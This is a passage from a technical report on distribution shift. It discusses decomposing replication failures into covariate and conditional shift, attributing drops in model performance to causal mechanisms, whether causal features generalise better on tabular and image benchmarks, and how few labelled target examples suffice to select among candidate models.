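The first measure uses the covariates themselves instead of φ_P(X). When the covariates barely affect the treatment effect, φ_P(X) hardly varies, and dividing by its standard deviation would give very unstable results.

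For most pairs of sites, the conditional shift measured in this way was no larger than the covariate shift. The two also tended to rise together. For instance, both tended to be larger between a site in the United States and one elsewhere than between two sites in the United States.

The covariate shift can explain so little despite being the stronger of the two because the change it causes also depends on how much the average effect varies across covariate groups. If t_X is 0.2 and that variation has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the covariate shift changes the effect by about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If, in the same example, t_Y|X is 0.1 and the rest of φ has a standard deviation of 2, the conditional shift changes the effect by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Reweighting then removes only 0.02 of a difference of 0.22, or 9%, even though the covariate shift is twice as strong.

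This pattern makes it possible to build an interval without target outcomes. Let θ̂_w be the reweighted estimate and s the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X), which we can estimate from the source. If the conditional shift is at most as strong as the covariate shift, the target's estimate lies within

θ̂_w ± t_X s.

With θ̂_w = 0.30, t_X = 0.1 and s = 2, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50. If the same sites have already tested other hypotheses, and the ratio t_Y|X/t_X was between −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of pairs, the analyst can narrow the interval to between 0.20 and 0.40. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of calibration by setting the range from randomly chosen hypotheses and applying it to the others.

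### The random-shift model

Why should changes in age or income say anything about changes in factors that nobody recorded? Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small accidents separate the target from the source:

1. Let U stand for all the unrecorded factors that affect the outcome. Divide the possible combinations of X and U into M pieces, each with the same probability in the source.
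2. Multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random positive number, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the target distribution.
3. Keep the treatment probabilities unchanged, since the experimenters set them.

As M grows, the many small changes combine as in the central limit theorem. For any function ψ of the treatment, X and U, the difference between its averages in a source sample and a target sample is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

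(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) Var(ψ) + δ² Var(E[ψ|X, U]).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and δ measures how strongly the population has changed. The random changes have no preferred direction, so they move recorded and unrecorded factors by similar amounts, measured in standard deviations. But much of the variation in φ comes from who happened to receive the treatment, which the shift does not affect. So φ moves less relative to its total variation than the covariates do.

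The model alone does not guarantee 95% coverage. For example, suppose two sites have 200 participants each, many covariates that barely affect the treatment effect, outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and individual treatment effects with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the variance formula, the interval θ̂_w ± t_X s covers about 95% of target estimates if δ is 0.2, but 83% if δ is 0.1. With no shift, coverage is only 68%, because t_X then consists only of sampling error and the interval extends one standard error to each side. The simple bound's good coverage is therefore an empirical finding about the sites studied. To reach a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest treating the ratio t_Y|X/t_X as normal with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.75. A 95% interval would then need to be about 1.5 times as wide as the simple bound.

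### Shifts that are not random

Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings like these projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same and fail in many small ways. They do not expect the random-shift model to hold if researchers deliberately recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another, or change an experiment's materials or procedure. If researchers match the recorded covariates exactly across sites, t_X is zero however much the unrecorded factors differ, and they may need a worst-case analysis instead. The bound would fail in the same way for the advertising firm's reversed policy, because the policy changed how often viewers bought the product but not how many users saw the video.

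Jin and colleagues also tested the bound on 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be diverse, using four hypotheses. Reweighting again gave too little coverage. The bound held for most pairs but was much wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that researchers who want diverse samples vary the characteristics they can see, which increases the covariate shift more than the conditional shift. Calibrating the range on some of the groups and applying it to the rest made the intervals much narrower.

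This approach falls between assuming no conditional shift and preparing for the worst one. For predictive models, Ai and Ren (2024) also reweight for the covariate shift, then protect the prediction intervals against any conditional shift up to a limit that the analyst chooses. Jin and colleagues instead infer a limit from the covariates. Their method doesn't require a causal diagram or a fully invariant P(y|x), but the analyst needs a reason to think that the hidden factors changed in the same haphazard way as the visible ones. The target's covariates cannot confirm this assumption about how the two populations came to differ.

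### When a replication fails

Comparing just two studies can show whether a particular explanation accounts for the difference between their results. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) divide the difference between an original result and its replication into sampling error, covariate shift, mediation shift and a residual. Mediation shift means that the treatment affected an intermediate variable, such as a person's mood, differently in the two studies.

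They estimate these parts by reweighting the replication's participants in two steps. First they match the participants to the original study on background characteristics and record how much the difference between the results shrinks. Then they also match how the intermediate variables responded to the treatment. The residual is the remaining difference that sampling error can't explain. They also correct for publication bias, since the original studies may have been published only because their results were significant.

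One of their examples concerns false memories. In a Dutch study, 82 students watched a video of a car crash, and half of them then followed a moving dot with their eyes while thinking about the crash. After reading a misleading account of it, this group answered on average 1.14 fewer of 15 questions correctly than the others. In an American replication with 120 students, the difference was only 0.09. The replicators suggested that depression might explain the smaller effect, because over 13% of their students had moderate or severe depression scores and none of the Dutch students did. But matching the two samples on depression, age, sex and first reactions to the video removed little or none of the gap between the two results, and what remained was large and statistically significant.

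In another example, American students who watched a comedy clip valued delayed payments at about $3 more than students who watched a nature clip. A British replication found a difference of 6 cents in the other direction. The replicators thought the clip had failed to cheer people up, perhaps because its comedian had since died. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler matched the two studies on how the clips had affected the students' moods, but the estimated effect in the replication was still negative. They think publication bias or an unrecorded factor is a more likely explanation for the difference between the studies.

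Reweighting can even increase the difference between two studies. In one simulation, extra reading before class helps students who know calculus much more than others. Everyone in the original study knows calculus, but only half of the replication's students do, and most of those are older. Because the original students are younger, reweighting the replication to match their ages gives more weight to its young students, few of whom know calculus. This increases the difference between the studies' true average effects from about 2.1 to 2.6 points on the test.

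The covariate part may be small because the populations barely differ in their recorded characteristics, or because those characteristics have little influence on the effect. A single pair of studies can also be too noisy to support any conclusion. A small covariate part also appears outside psychology experiments with students. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2023) compared several sites in a set of welfare-to-work experiments, and Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler report that changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences there.

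### Drops in prediction performance

For a predictive model f, the same algebra applies to its loss. Let ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x) be its expected loss at input x in the source and the target. Then

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_Q[ℓ_P(X)] − E_P[ℓ_P(X)]) + E_Q[ℓ_Q(X) − ℓ_P(X)].

A developer can estimate the loss due to a change in P(x) by reweighting held-out source data, but needs target labels to estimate the loss due to a change in P(y|x). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates these two losses. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler cite its results as part of the evidence that covariates often explain only a small share of a shift.

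Reweighting can remove the first part from an estimated effect, but not always from a model's error. If covariates explain 80% of the difference between two effects, correct weights remove that 80% from the estimate. If they explain 80% of a model's extra error, the developer could have used correct weights to predict that share of the error, but training with those weights may not prevent it. The new cases may be harder, as the nursing-home patients seem to have been for the Barthel tool.

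*Understanding covariate shift in model performance* (2016) compared ordinary and reweighted classifiers on six real datasets whose inputs had shifted, and found no obvious advantage for reweighting. Weighted training does not always help even under covariate shift, so this result does not show that P(y|x) had changed.

### Assigning a drop to mechanisms

A developer who knows only that P(y|x) has changed does not know what to repair. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide a change in performance among the mechanisms of a causal diagram. They switch mechanisms from their source version to their target version, alone and in combination, and use reweighted data to estimate the model's loss in each case.

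The example is again the model that predicts that nobody has cancer. In the target population, the share of people who smoke has fallen from 50% to 10%, and the risk of cancer among smokers has halved.

| What has changed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Only the number of smokers | 1.9% |
| Only the risk among smokers | 3.0% |
| Both | 1.4% |

Changing the number of smokers lowers the error by 3.6 points if that change comes first, but by only 1.6 points if it comes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages each change's effect over all possible orders. It assigns 2.6 points to the number of smokers and 1.5 to the risk among them, for a total of 4.1 points, the full change.

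The method needs labelled target data, overlap and a correct diagram in which every variable is observed. Zhang and colleagues use two pairs of populations to show why the diagram matters. In the first pair, X causes Y and the distribution of X changes. In the second, Y causes X and the distribution of Y changes. A given linear model loses exactly the same amount of performance in both pairs, but a different mechanism causes the loss in each.

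Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested on hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between such hospitals, so they removed some older patients from the training data to create a larger shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. This result shows that the method can detect a shift the researchers made themselves, but it doesn't measure how much age matters between real hospitals.

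The attribution was still useful for deciding what to do next. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the combined data from both regions or on the 250 available Southern patients alone. Because older patients were under-represented in the source data, adding them would also have reduced the need for large weights.

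Zhang and colleagues' result on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, was the opposite of the replication findings. They trained a model at each hospital to recognise tumours and tested it at the other four. They attributed most of the loss of accuracy to changes in P(x), the distribution of the images, and little to changes in P(y|x). One plausible reason is that an image contains most of what determines its label, whereas a person's age and income predict little about how that person will respond to an experiment.

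Even this result depends on overlap between the hospitals' images and on the causal diagram. If a classifier can easily tell two hospitals' images apart, the weights become extreme and the attribution unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report some variance in their weighting estimates. They draw the arrow from image to label because pathologists label the images by looking at them. If the arrow ran from tumour to image instead, the method would split the same loss between changes in how common tumours are and changes in how they look, and a difference in staining between hospitals would count as a change in P(x|y).

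## Do causal predictors do better on real test data?

In the largest test on tabular data, models that used only likely causes of the outcome were never more accurate in a new population than models that used every available feature. An earlier comparison on images found that IRM and similar methods did not reliably outperform ERM. Critics reply that few of these datasets contain the kind of shift that causal methods protect against.

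### Sixteen tables and three sets of features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that splits each dataset into a source and a target population. Five of the 16 give an idea of the range:

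| Task | Target population | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South of the United States | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

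Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, relying on published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features that plausibly affect the outcome, and features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

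For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Diet and obesity are only arguably causal, because people often change their diet after a diagnosis and insulin therapy can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

On each set of features, they trained boosted decision trees, neural networks for tabular data and several methods designed for distribution shift. The causal methods were IRM and four relatives, including REx, which penalises differences in risk between training environments. The causal methods need at least two training environments, which only eight tasks had. They tried 50 settings for each method and kept the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

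### More features, more accuracy

In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, or were statistically tied for it, on both source and target data. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using only causal features. In seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

In Nastl and Hardt's plots, target accuracy spans about 20 percentage points for income, from the constant guess to the best model, but only one or two points for diabetes and unemployment. In the unemployment task, about 95% of the target population have the same label, so a constant guess is hard to beat.

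In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between source and target with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where the model predicted survival for everyone. A small drop means little when a model makes the same prediction for everyone. In the smoking example, the accuracy of a model that predicts that nobody has cancer rises from 94.5% at hospital A to 98.1% at hospital B, although the model has learned nothing.

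In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, these features alone did no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. The smoking example shows how a feature that is no help alone can help in combination. At hospital A, the risk of cancer is 10% for smokers and 41% for people losing weight, so with either feature alone the best prediction is always no. For smokers who are losing weight, the risk is 57%, so the best prediction becomes yes. At hospital C, wider screening lowers that risk to 40%, so predicting yes for this group is wrong more often than right, and the extra feature reduces accuracy.

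The causal methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from the data also did poorly. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. An older method, the PC algorithm, did so in four of 14, and it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check whether the result depended on how they had classified the features. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set of features. The exception was a task about whether pupils solve exercises in an online learning tool. All the subsets that did better on that task left out the skill that the exercise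 tests, which is clearly a cause of whether a pupil gets it right. Nobody has explained this yet, but it doesn't support using only causal features.

### Why all the features might win

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If the populations are reweighted versions of one another (in this report's terms, covariate shift with overlap, given all the features), the best classifier for one is the best for all. A model that predicts nearly as well as possible in the source then does so in the target too, and leaving out features only discards information.

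That assumption is unlikely to hold exactly in the high blood pressure task, where the source data include no overweight people. If body weight is among the features, overlap fails. If it isn't, the two populations differ in an unrecorded cause of the outcome.

A weaker assumption is enough for accuracy, though. If a patient's risk rises from 10% to 40%, the best yes-or-no answer is still no, so the best classifier doesn't change. But a hospital that uses the predicted risks themselves would greatly underestimate this patient's risk. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion when they repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but this measure also scores only yes-or-no answers. Their results therefore support using all features for classification more strongly than for estimating risks.

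### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study's data do not meet the assumptions of the theory. They looked at income, voting and public health insurance, three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all-features models. Plots in Nastl and Hardt's own appendix show how much conditional shift each feature has in these tasks.

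Many of the features that shifted most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal. These include place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with thinking or seeing for public insurance. Many features outside the causal sets barely shifted. A model with all features could rely on these stable ones, so Machlanski and colleagues find it unsurprising that it did better.

They conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unobserved causes affect the outcome, as in the asbestos example. Machlanski and colleagues add that a dataset rarely contains every cause of the outcome.

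Another possibility is that the mechanism differs between populations, which Nastl and Hardt think is normal in social science. They cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. Similarly, the way employers treat workers of different races may differ between New England and other regions. Race would then be a real cause of income, but its effect would vary by region.

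The other possibility is that looking at features one at a time exaggerates the problem. In theory, the distribution of Y is stable given all its direct causes together, but it may change given only one of them. In the asbestos example, the risk given smoking alone changes even though the risk given both causes does not. A large shift for a single causal feature is therefore a reason to suspect that the full set of causes is unstable, but it doesn't prove it.

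### When the ranking flips

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features do win. They generated data from

y = ax + s b·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s controls the shift. The source has s = 1. When the target also had s = 1, a linear regression on all features did better. When the target had s = −1, so that the relation between r and y was reversed, the regression on x alone did better.

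To find where the ranking changes, suppose there is one feature r, a and b are both 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With enough source data, the all-features model predicts x + r and the other model predicts x. Their mean squared errors in the target are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s², so x alone is better whenever s is below ½. This happens once the relation with r loses more than half of its strength, even if it doesn't reverse.

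The equation is an odd example of causal prediction because it generates y from r, which makes r a cause of y. In a cleaner version, y = x + noise and r = sy + noise, so r is an effect of y. The best source model is then (x + r)/2. The table gives the mean squared errors in the target for both versions.

| s in the target | Original: all features | Original: x only | r as an effect: all features | r as an effect: x only |
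|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |

In the cleaner version, the error of the causal model never changes, and the all-features model does better until s falls below about 0.38.

This agrees with the theorem that Nastl and Hardt set out to test. Suppose the features include every direct cause of Y, and the target differs from the source only through interventions on the features. Then the causal model f_c satisfies

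R_Q(f_c) ≤ min_f sup_Q′ R_Q′(f),

where Q′ ranges over all such interventions, however large. So no other model has a lower worst-case risk. The theorem does not say that the causal model is best under a mild shift, and in the table it isn't. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations of their own and also found that causal features need a strong shift before they win.

### Can anyone pick the stable features?

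Both sides therefore accept the theorem and agree that its assumptions probably fail in these datasets. But Machlanski and colleagues see this as a weakness in the study's method, because Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. The plots that reveal the instability, however, compare outcomes in the source and the target, so a developer without target labels cannot make them. Nastl and Hardt read the research on each task and still chose features that shifted, and most developers would probably do no better.

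A developer can check stability between several labelled source environments, as invariant causal prediction and IRM do in different ways. These methods did not help in the study either. However, Nastl and Hardt chose each method's settings by source accuracy, which may favour a weak penalty and therefore a model close to ERM. Nastl and Hardt fixed the hand-picked feature sets before training, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

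So the reply is a defense of the theorem but not of the advice people often draw from it, to train only on causes. The theorem is useful when someone has a specific reason to expect a particular relationship to change. Nastl and Hardt themselves describe such a case. In the 1990s, researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for doctors to treat them at home. The training data came from hospitals, which sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. This care lowered their risk of death below that of other patients, so in the data they wrongly appeared safe to send home.

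Keeping only causal features would not have prevented this mistake, because asthma does affect survival. In these data it does so partly through a hospital policy:

asthma → intensive care → death.

A patient treated at home does not get intensive care, so the shift node points to intensive care. The helpful causal knowledge here is which mechanism will change when the model is put to its new use, and a list of causal features does not include that.

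### Ordinary training on images

The results on tables repeat an older finding about images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group DRO. For each dataset they hid one environment, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched or beat the best methods. On four datasets they also compared its average target accuracy with the best published results:

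| Dataset | What differs between environments | Best earlier result | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of handwritten digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Source of the photos | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Style of the picture | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this lead may come from a better training setup. For all but the digit datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work and trained on randomly cropped and recoloured images. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every algorithm got the same network and images. The version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms.

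Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also showed that much earlier work had not specified how to choose an algorithm's settings, such as the size of IRM's penalty, without target labels. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out source data assumes that the target resembles the source. On the coloured digits, this rule selects models that rely on colour. Holding out each training environment in turn assumes that the target differs from the training environments about as much as they differ from each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

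### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

On most benchmarks, higher source accuracy goes with higher target accuracy across many models, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. If relying on spurious features seriously hurt target performance, we would expect some models to gain source accuracy but lose target accuracy.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line cannot test robustness to spurious features. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on such features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show the pattern. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation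 Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), describes one such condition, that the non-causal relationship must reverse in the target or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the simulation above, this requires an s below ½ or 0.38.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model could miss patients who still need a diagnosis, because they have no tube, and a test set full of treated patients would not reveal these errors.

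Averages can hide such failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. They searched for the subset of examples on which source and target accuracy were most negatively correlated, and checked the result on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

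| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on all target images and −0.60 on the subset. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions affecting the lung lining. In the wildlife photos, the subset contains partly hidden animals and infrared images, and the other photos look more like the training data.

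A search that picks examples to produce a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The X-ray subset has almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set, so a different mix of labels does not explain the result, which seems to reflect something real about those images.

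On the full set of X-rays, the model with the best source accuracy usually has the best target accuracy too, because its gains on the other 23% of images outweigh its losses on the subset. A hospital should therefore not necessarily avoid that model. The model is risky when the target population consists mostly of patients like those in the subset, but a negative correlation alone does not show that IRM or any other existing method would do better on them.

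Specialised methods sometimes beat ERM when the spurious feature is simple and shifts strongly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (January 2026) reports target accuracy 38.9% above ERM's on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model about the type of bird, and 49.5% above it on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Its method also uses a small amount of unlabelled target data. Several competing methods did worse than ERM.

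On coloured digits, the advantage also depends on the amount of data and the training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods with a model trained on grey images. With 500 training examples, the grey model reached 82% in the target, IRM 72% and ERM 69%. With 2,000, the figures were 93%, 91% and 90%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods fail badly when colour has the opposite meaning in the target, but that their worst results improve a lot if one training environment already contains the reversal.

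The argument about benchmarks could rule out every dataset on which ERM succeeds, and ERM could then never win. The audit can show that a dataset does not test for reliance on spurious features, but it cannot show how often real targets contain a reversal. The populations in TableShift differ in ways that developers encounter, such as region, insurance and schooling. Nastl and Hardt reasonably ask proponents of causal methods for real datasets on which those methods succeed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which would supply strong shifts that nobody designed to favour one side.

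### Large pretrained models

Training on very broad data prevents some of these failures because fewer inputs are unfamiliar. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on many kinds of picture. To find out why, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on web data that contained only natural photos or only renditions, such as drawings. These models generalised to other kinds of picture only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller photo collection. CLIP therefore seems to be robust largely because its training data already include most kinds of picture, which provides the overlap described earlier.

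This also makes the old benchmarks harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard benchmarks do not separate their environments well and that CLIP scores highly on them without further training, possibly because it was trained on similar or identical images.

Training on many examples of misleading features also helps. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters. The more types of spurious correlation the training set contained, the better the models did on types they had not seen, but the worse they did on ordinary questions. The models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer. All these experiments used models that are old by late-2026 standards, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

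Broader training data cannot show how the relationship between features and labels changes in a new population. This conditional shift is rarely a problem for images, because an image almost determines its label, but a row in a table says much less about its label. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation may have different chances of a high income in New England and in Texas, and records from all the other states will not show how large the difference is. Foundation models for tables have the same limit, even though they train on a great many real or synthetic datasets, unless their inputs include something that reveals how the new population differs.

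## How far can a few labelled test examples replace causal knowledge?

A few labelled examples from the target domain can show which of several source-trained models works there, even when nobody knows which mechanisms have changed. They are usually too few to train a good model from scratch. Causal knowledge is still useful for choosing a short list of models that includes a good one.

### What a label adds

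In the lung disease example, the unlabelled forms were consistent with a risk of 20%, 50% or 6% for patients without a tick, depending on the assumption. If the target hospital diagnoses 50 randomly chosen patients, about 16 of them will have no tick. On average, 3 of these 16 will be sick under covariate shift, 8 under label shift, and 1 if staff only tick the box more readily. Fifty labels would therefore usually rule out at least one of these assumptions.

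Learning from target labels alone requires many labels when there are many inputs. A model's excess risk is the amount by which its target risk exceeds that of the best linear model for the target. Linear regression with d inputs and n_Q target labels has an excess risk of about σ²d/n_Q, where σ² is the noise variance. With 20 inputs and σ² = 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 2,000 labels.

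*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how far source data can reduce this number. Its method trains one linear model on the source data for each feature set that might be invariant, then uses the target labels to choose among these models.

### Two candidates for skin cancer

In their example, skin cancer has two causes, GP and SE, and two symptoms, MC and MT. The source and target populations have different skin tones, so the diagram has a shift node on MC. The mechanism behind the cancer is the same in both populations, but the mechanism behind MT may differ. There are therefore two candidate sets of predictors, {GP, SE} and {GP, SE, MT}. If MT's mechanism differs, only {GP, SE} is invariant. If it doesn't, {GP, SE, MT} is also invariant and predicts better, because MT contains information about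 the cancer that the causes lack.

Kostin and colleagues also give a numerical version, in which every noise term has variance 1:

- cancer = GP + SE + noise
- MC = cancer + noise
- MT = cancer + noise.

In the target, something adds t to each of GP, SE and MC, while MT's mechanism stays the same. The table gives each model's mean squared error in the target after training on unlimited source data.

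| Shift t | GP alone | Both causes | Both causes and MT | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.11 |

The model with all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2. So even someone who knows the whole diagram and which mechanisms shift can't choose between the last two columns without knowing how large the shift is.

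If the analyst doesn't know the diagram and has two source environments that differ only in GP, invariant causal prediction returns GP alone. GP is a cause, so the method's guarantee holds, but the model is the worst in the table because it leaves out SE, which also shifts. All eight feature sets that contain GP pass the invariance tests, including the one with both causes and MT. Kostin and colleagues therefore keep every set that passes and use the target labels to choose among them.

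In 3,000 simulations, the procedure could not reliably eliminate bad candidates at medium shifts with four labels, and it did worse the longer the list of candidates was. With eight labels it did much better. At large shifts its error fell to about 0.5 with either number of labels, even when it started from all 16 subsets of the features and so used no causal knowledge.

An analyst who trusts the diagram and is sure that the mechanism behind the cancer has not changed could learn something from unlabelled data here too. If MT is higher than before among people with the same GP and SE, the mechanism behind MT must have changed. Labels are useful when the analyst is unsure of either assumption.

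### How large the gap must be

Let Δ be the gap in target risk between the best candidate and another one. Suppose that the source data are unlimited and that the best candidate is close to the best linear model for the target. Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure then matches the best of M candidates if all the gaps are larger than the order of log(M)/n_Q. Leaving out the terms for the confidence level, their bound is

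excess risk ≤ min{C d/n_Q, ε* + Δ_max}.

Here C is a constant and ε* is the best candidate's excess risk. Δ_max is the largest gap we may fail to detect from the labels. It is at most a constant times ε* + log(M)/n_Q. If every gap exceeds this bound, Δ_max is zero.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better when there are two candidates. In the problem they construct, cases come in two equally common types. One candidate predicts √Δ for type A and 0 for type B, and the other does the reverse. In the target, one candidate correctly predicts the average outcome for each type, but individual outcomes have noise with variance 1. The labels help identify that candidate only through the difference between the two types' average outcomes. The true difference is √Δ or −√Δ, and the labels estimate it with a standard error of about 2/√n_Q. If Δ is 0.01, picking the candidate that fits better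 is wrong about 31% of the time with 100 labels and 6% with 1,000. With six labels, any rule for picking one candidate is wrong at least 44% of the time for one of the two possible targets. A similar limit applies to algorithms that may combine the candidates or ignore them. When n_Q is below the order of 1/Δ, each such algorithm has some fixed chance of an excess risk of Δ/8 or more on some problem of this kind.

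However, choosing the wrong one of two candidates increases the risk by only Δ, which in this regime is below the order of 1/n_Q. With 20 features and 100 labels, target-only regression has an excess risk of about 0.2, while log(2)/100 is 0.007. So a short list that contains a very good candidate can still be useful when the labels can't identify the best one.

These bounds also give a rough estimate of how many labels causal knowledge can replace. Without causal knowledge, the list contains all 2^d feature sets, and log(M) is d times as large as it is for two candidates. By the upper bound, cutting the list to two reduces the number of labels needed to detect a given gap by a factor of d. The true reduction may be smaller, because it is not known whether the log(M) factor is necessary. Causal knowledge also can't always shorten the list. If a disease has ten symptoms and the mechanism behind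 any of them may have changed, any of the 1,024 subsets could be the best one for some target, even if the analyst knows the whole causal diagram.

### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

With d features, target-only regression needs on the order of d/ε labels to reach an excess risk of ε. When the gaps between candidates are large, Kostin and colleagues' procedure needs a number of labels that does not depend on ε. They give this number as order d in their introduction and d log(d) in the detailed conditions. For 20 features, ignoring constants, d log(d) is about 60 labels, while target-only regression needs 2,000 for ε = 0.01 and 20,000 for ε = 0.001. But the procedure uses the labels only to choose among the candidates, so one of them must already achieve the desired excess risk.

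When a large shift is added to the variables of a linear model, a handful of labels is enough to rule out nearly any candidate that isn't invariant, because its target risk grows like t², where t is the size of the shift. The gap in target risk between two invariant candidates does not grow with the shift. In the skin cancer example, the gap between the model with both causes and the one that also uses MT stays at 0.5.

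### Why cross-validation can need a larger gap

Kostin and colleagues point out that choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss on the target labels, as in ordinary cross-validation, may require a gap of order √(log(M)/n_Q). When there are many labels, this is much larger than log(M)/n_Q.

The difference between two models' losses is noisy, and the noise grows with the distance between their predictions. Suppose that σ² = 1, that two models' predictions typically differ by 1, and that their risks differ by 0.01. The difference between their losses on a single example has a standard deviation of about 2, so it takes about 40,000 labels to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

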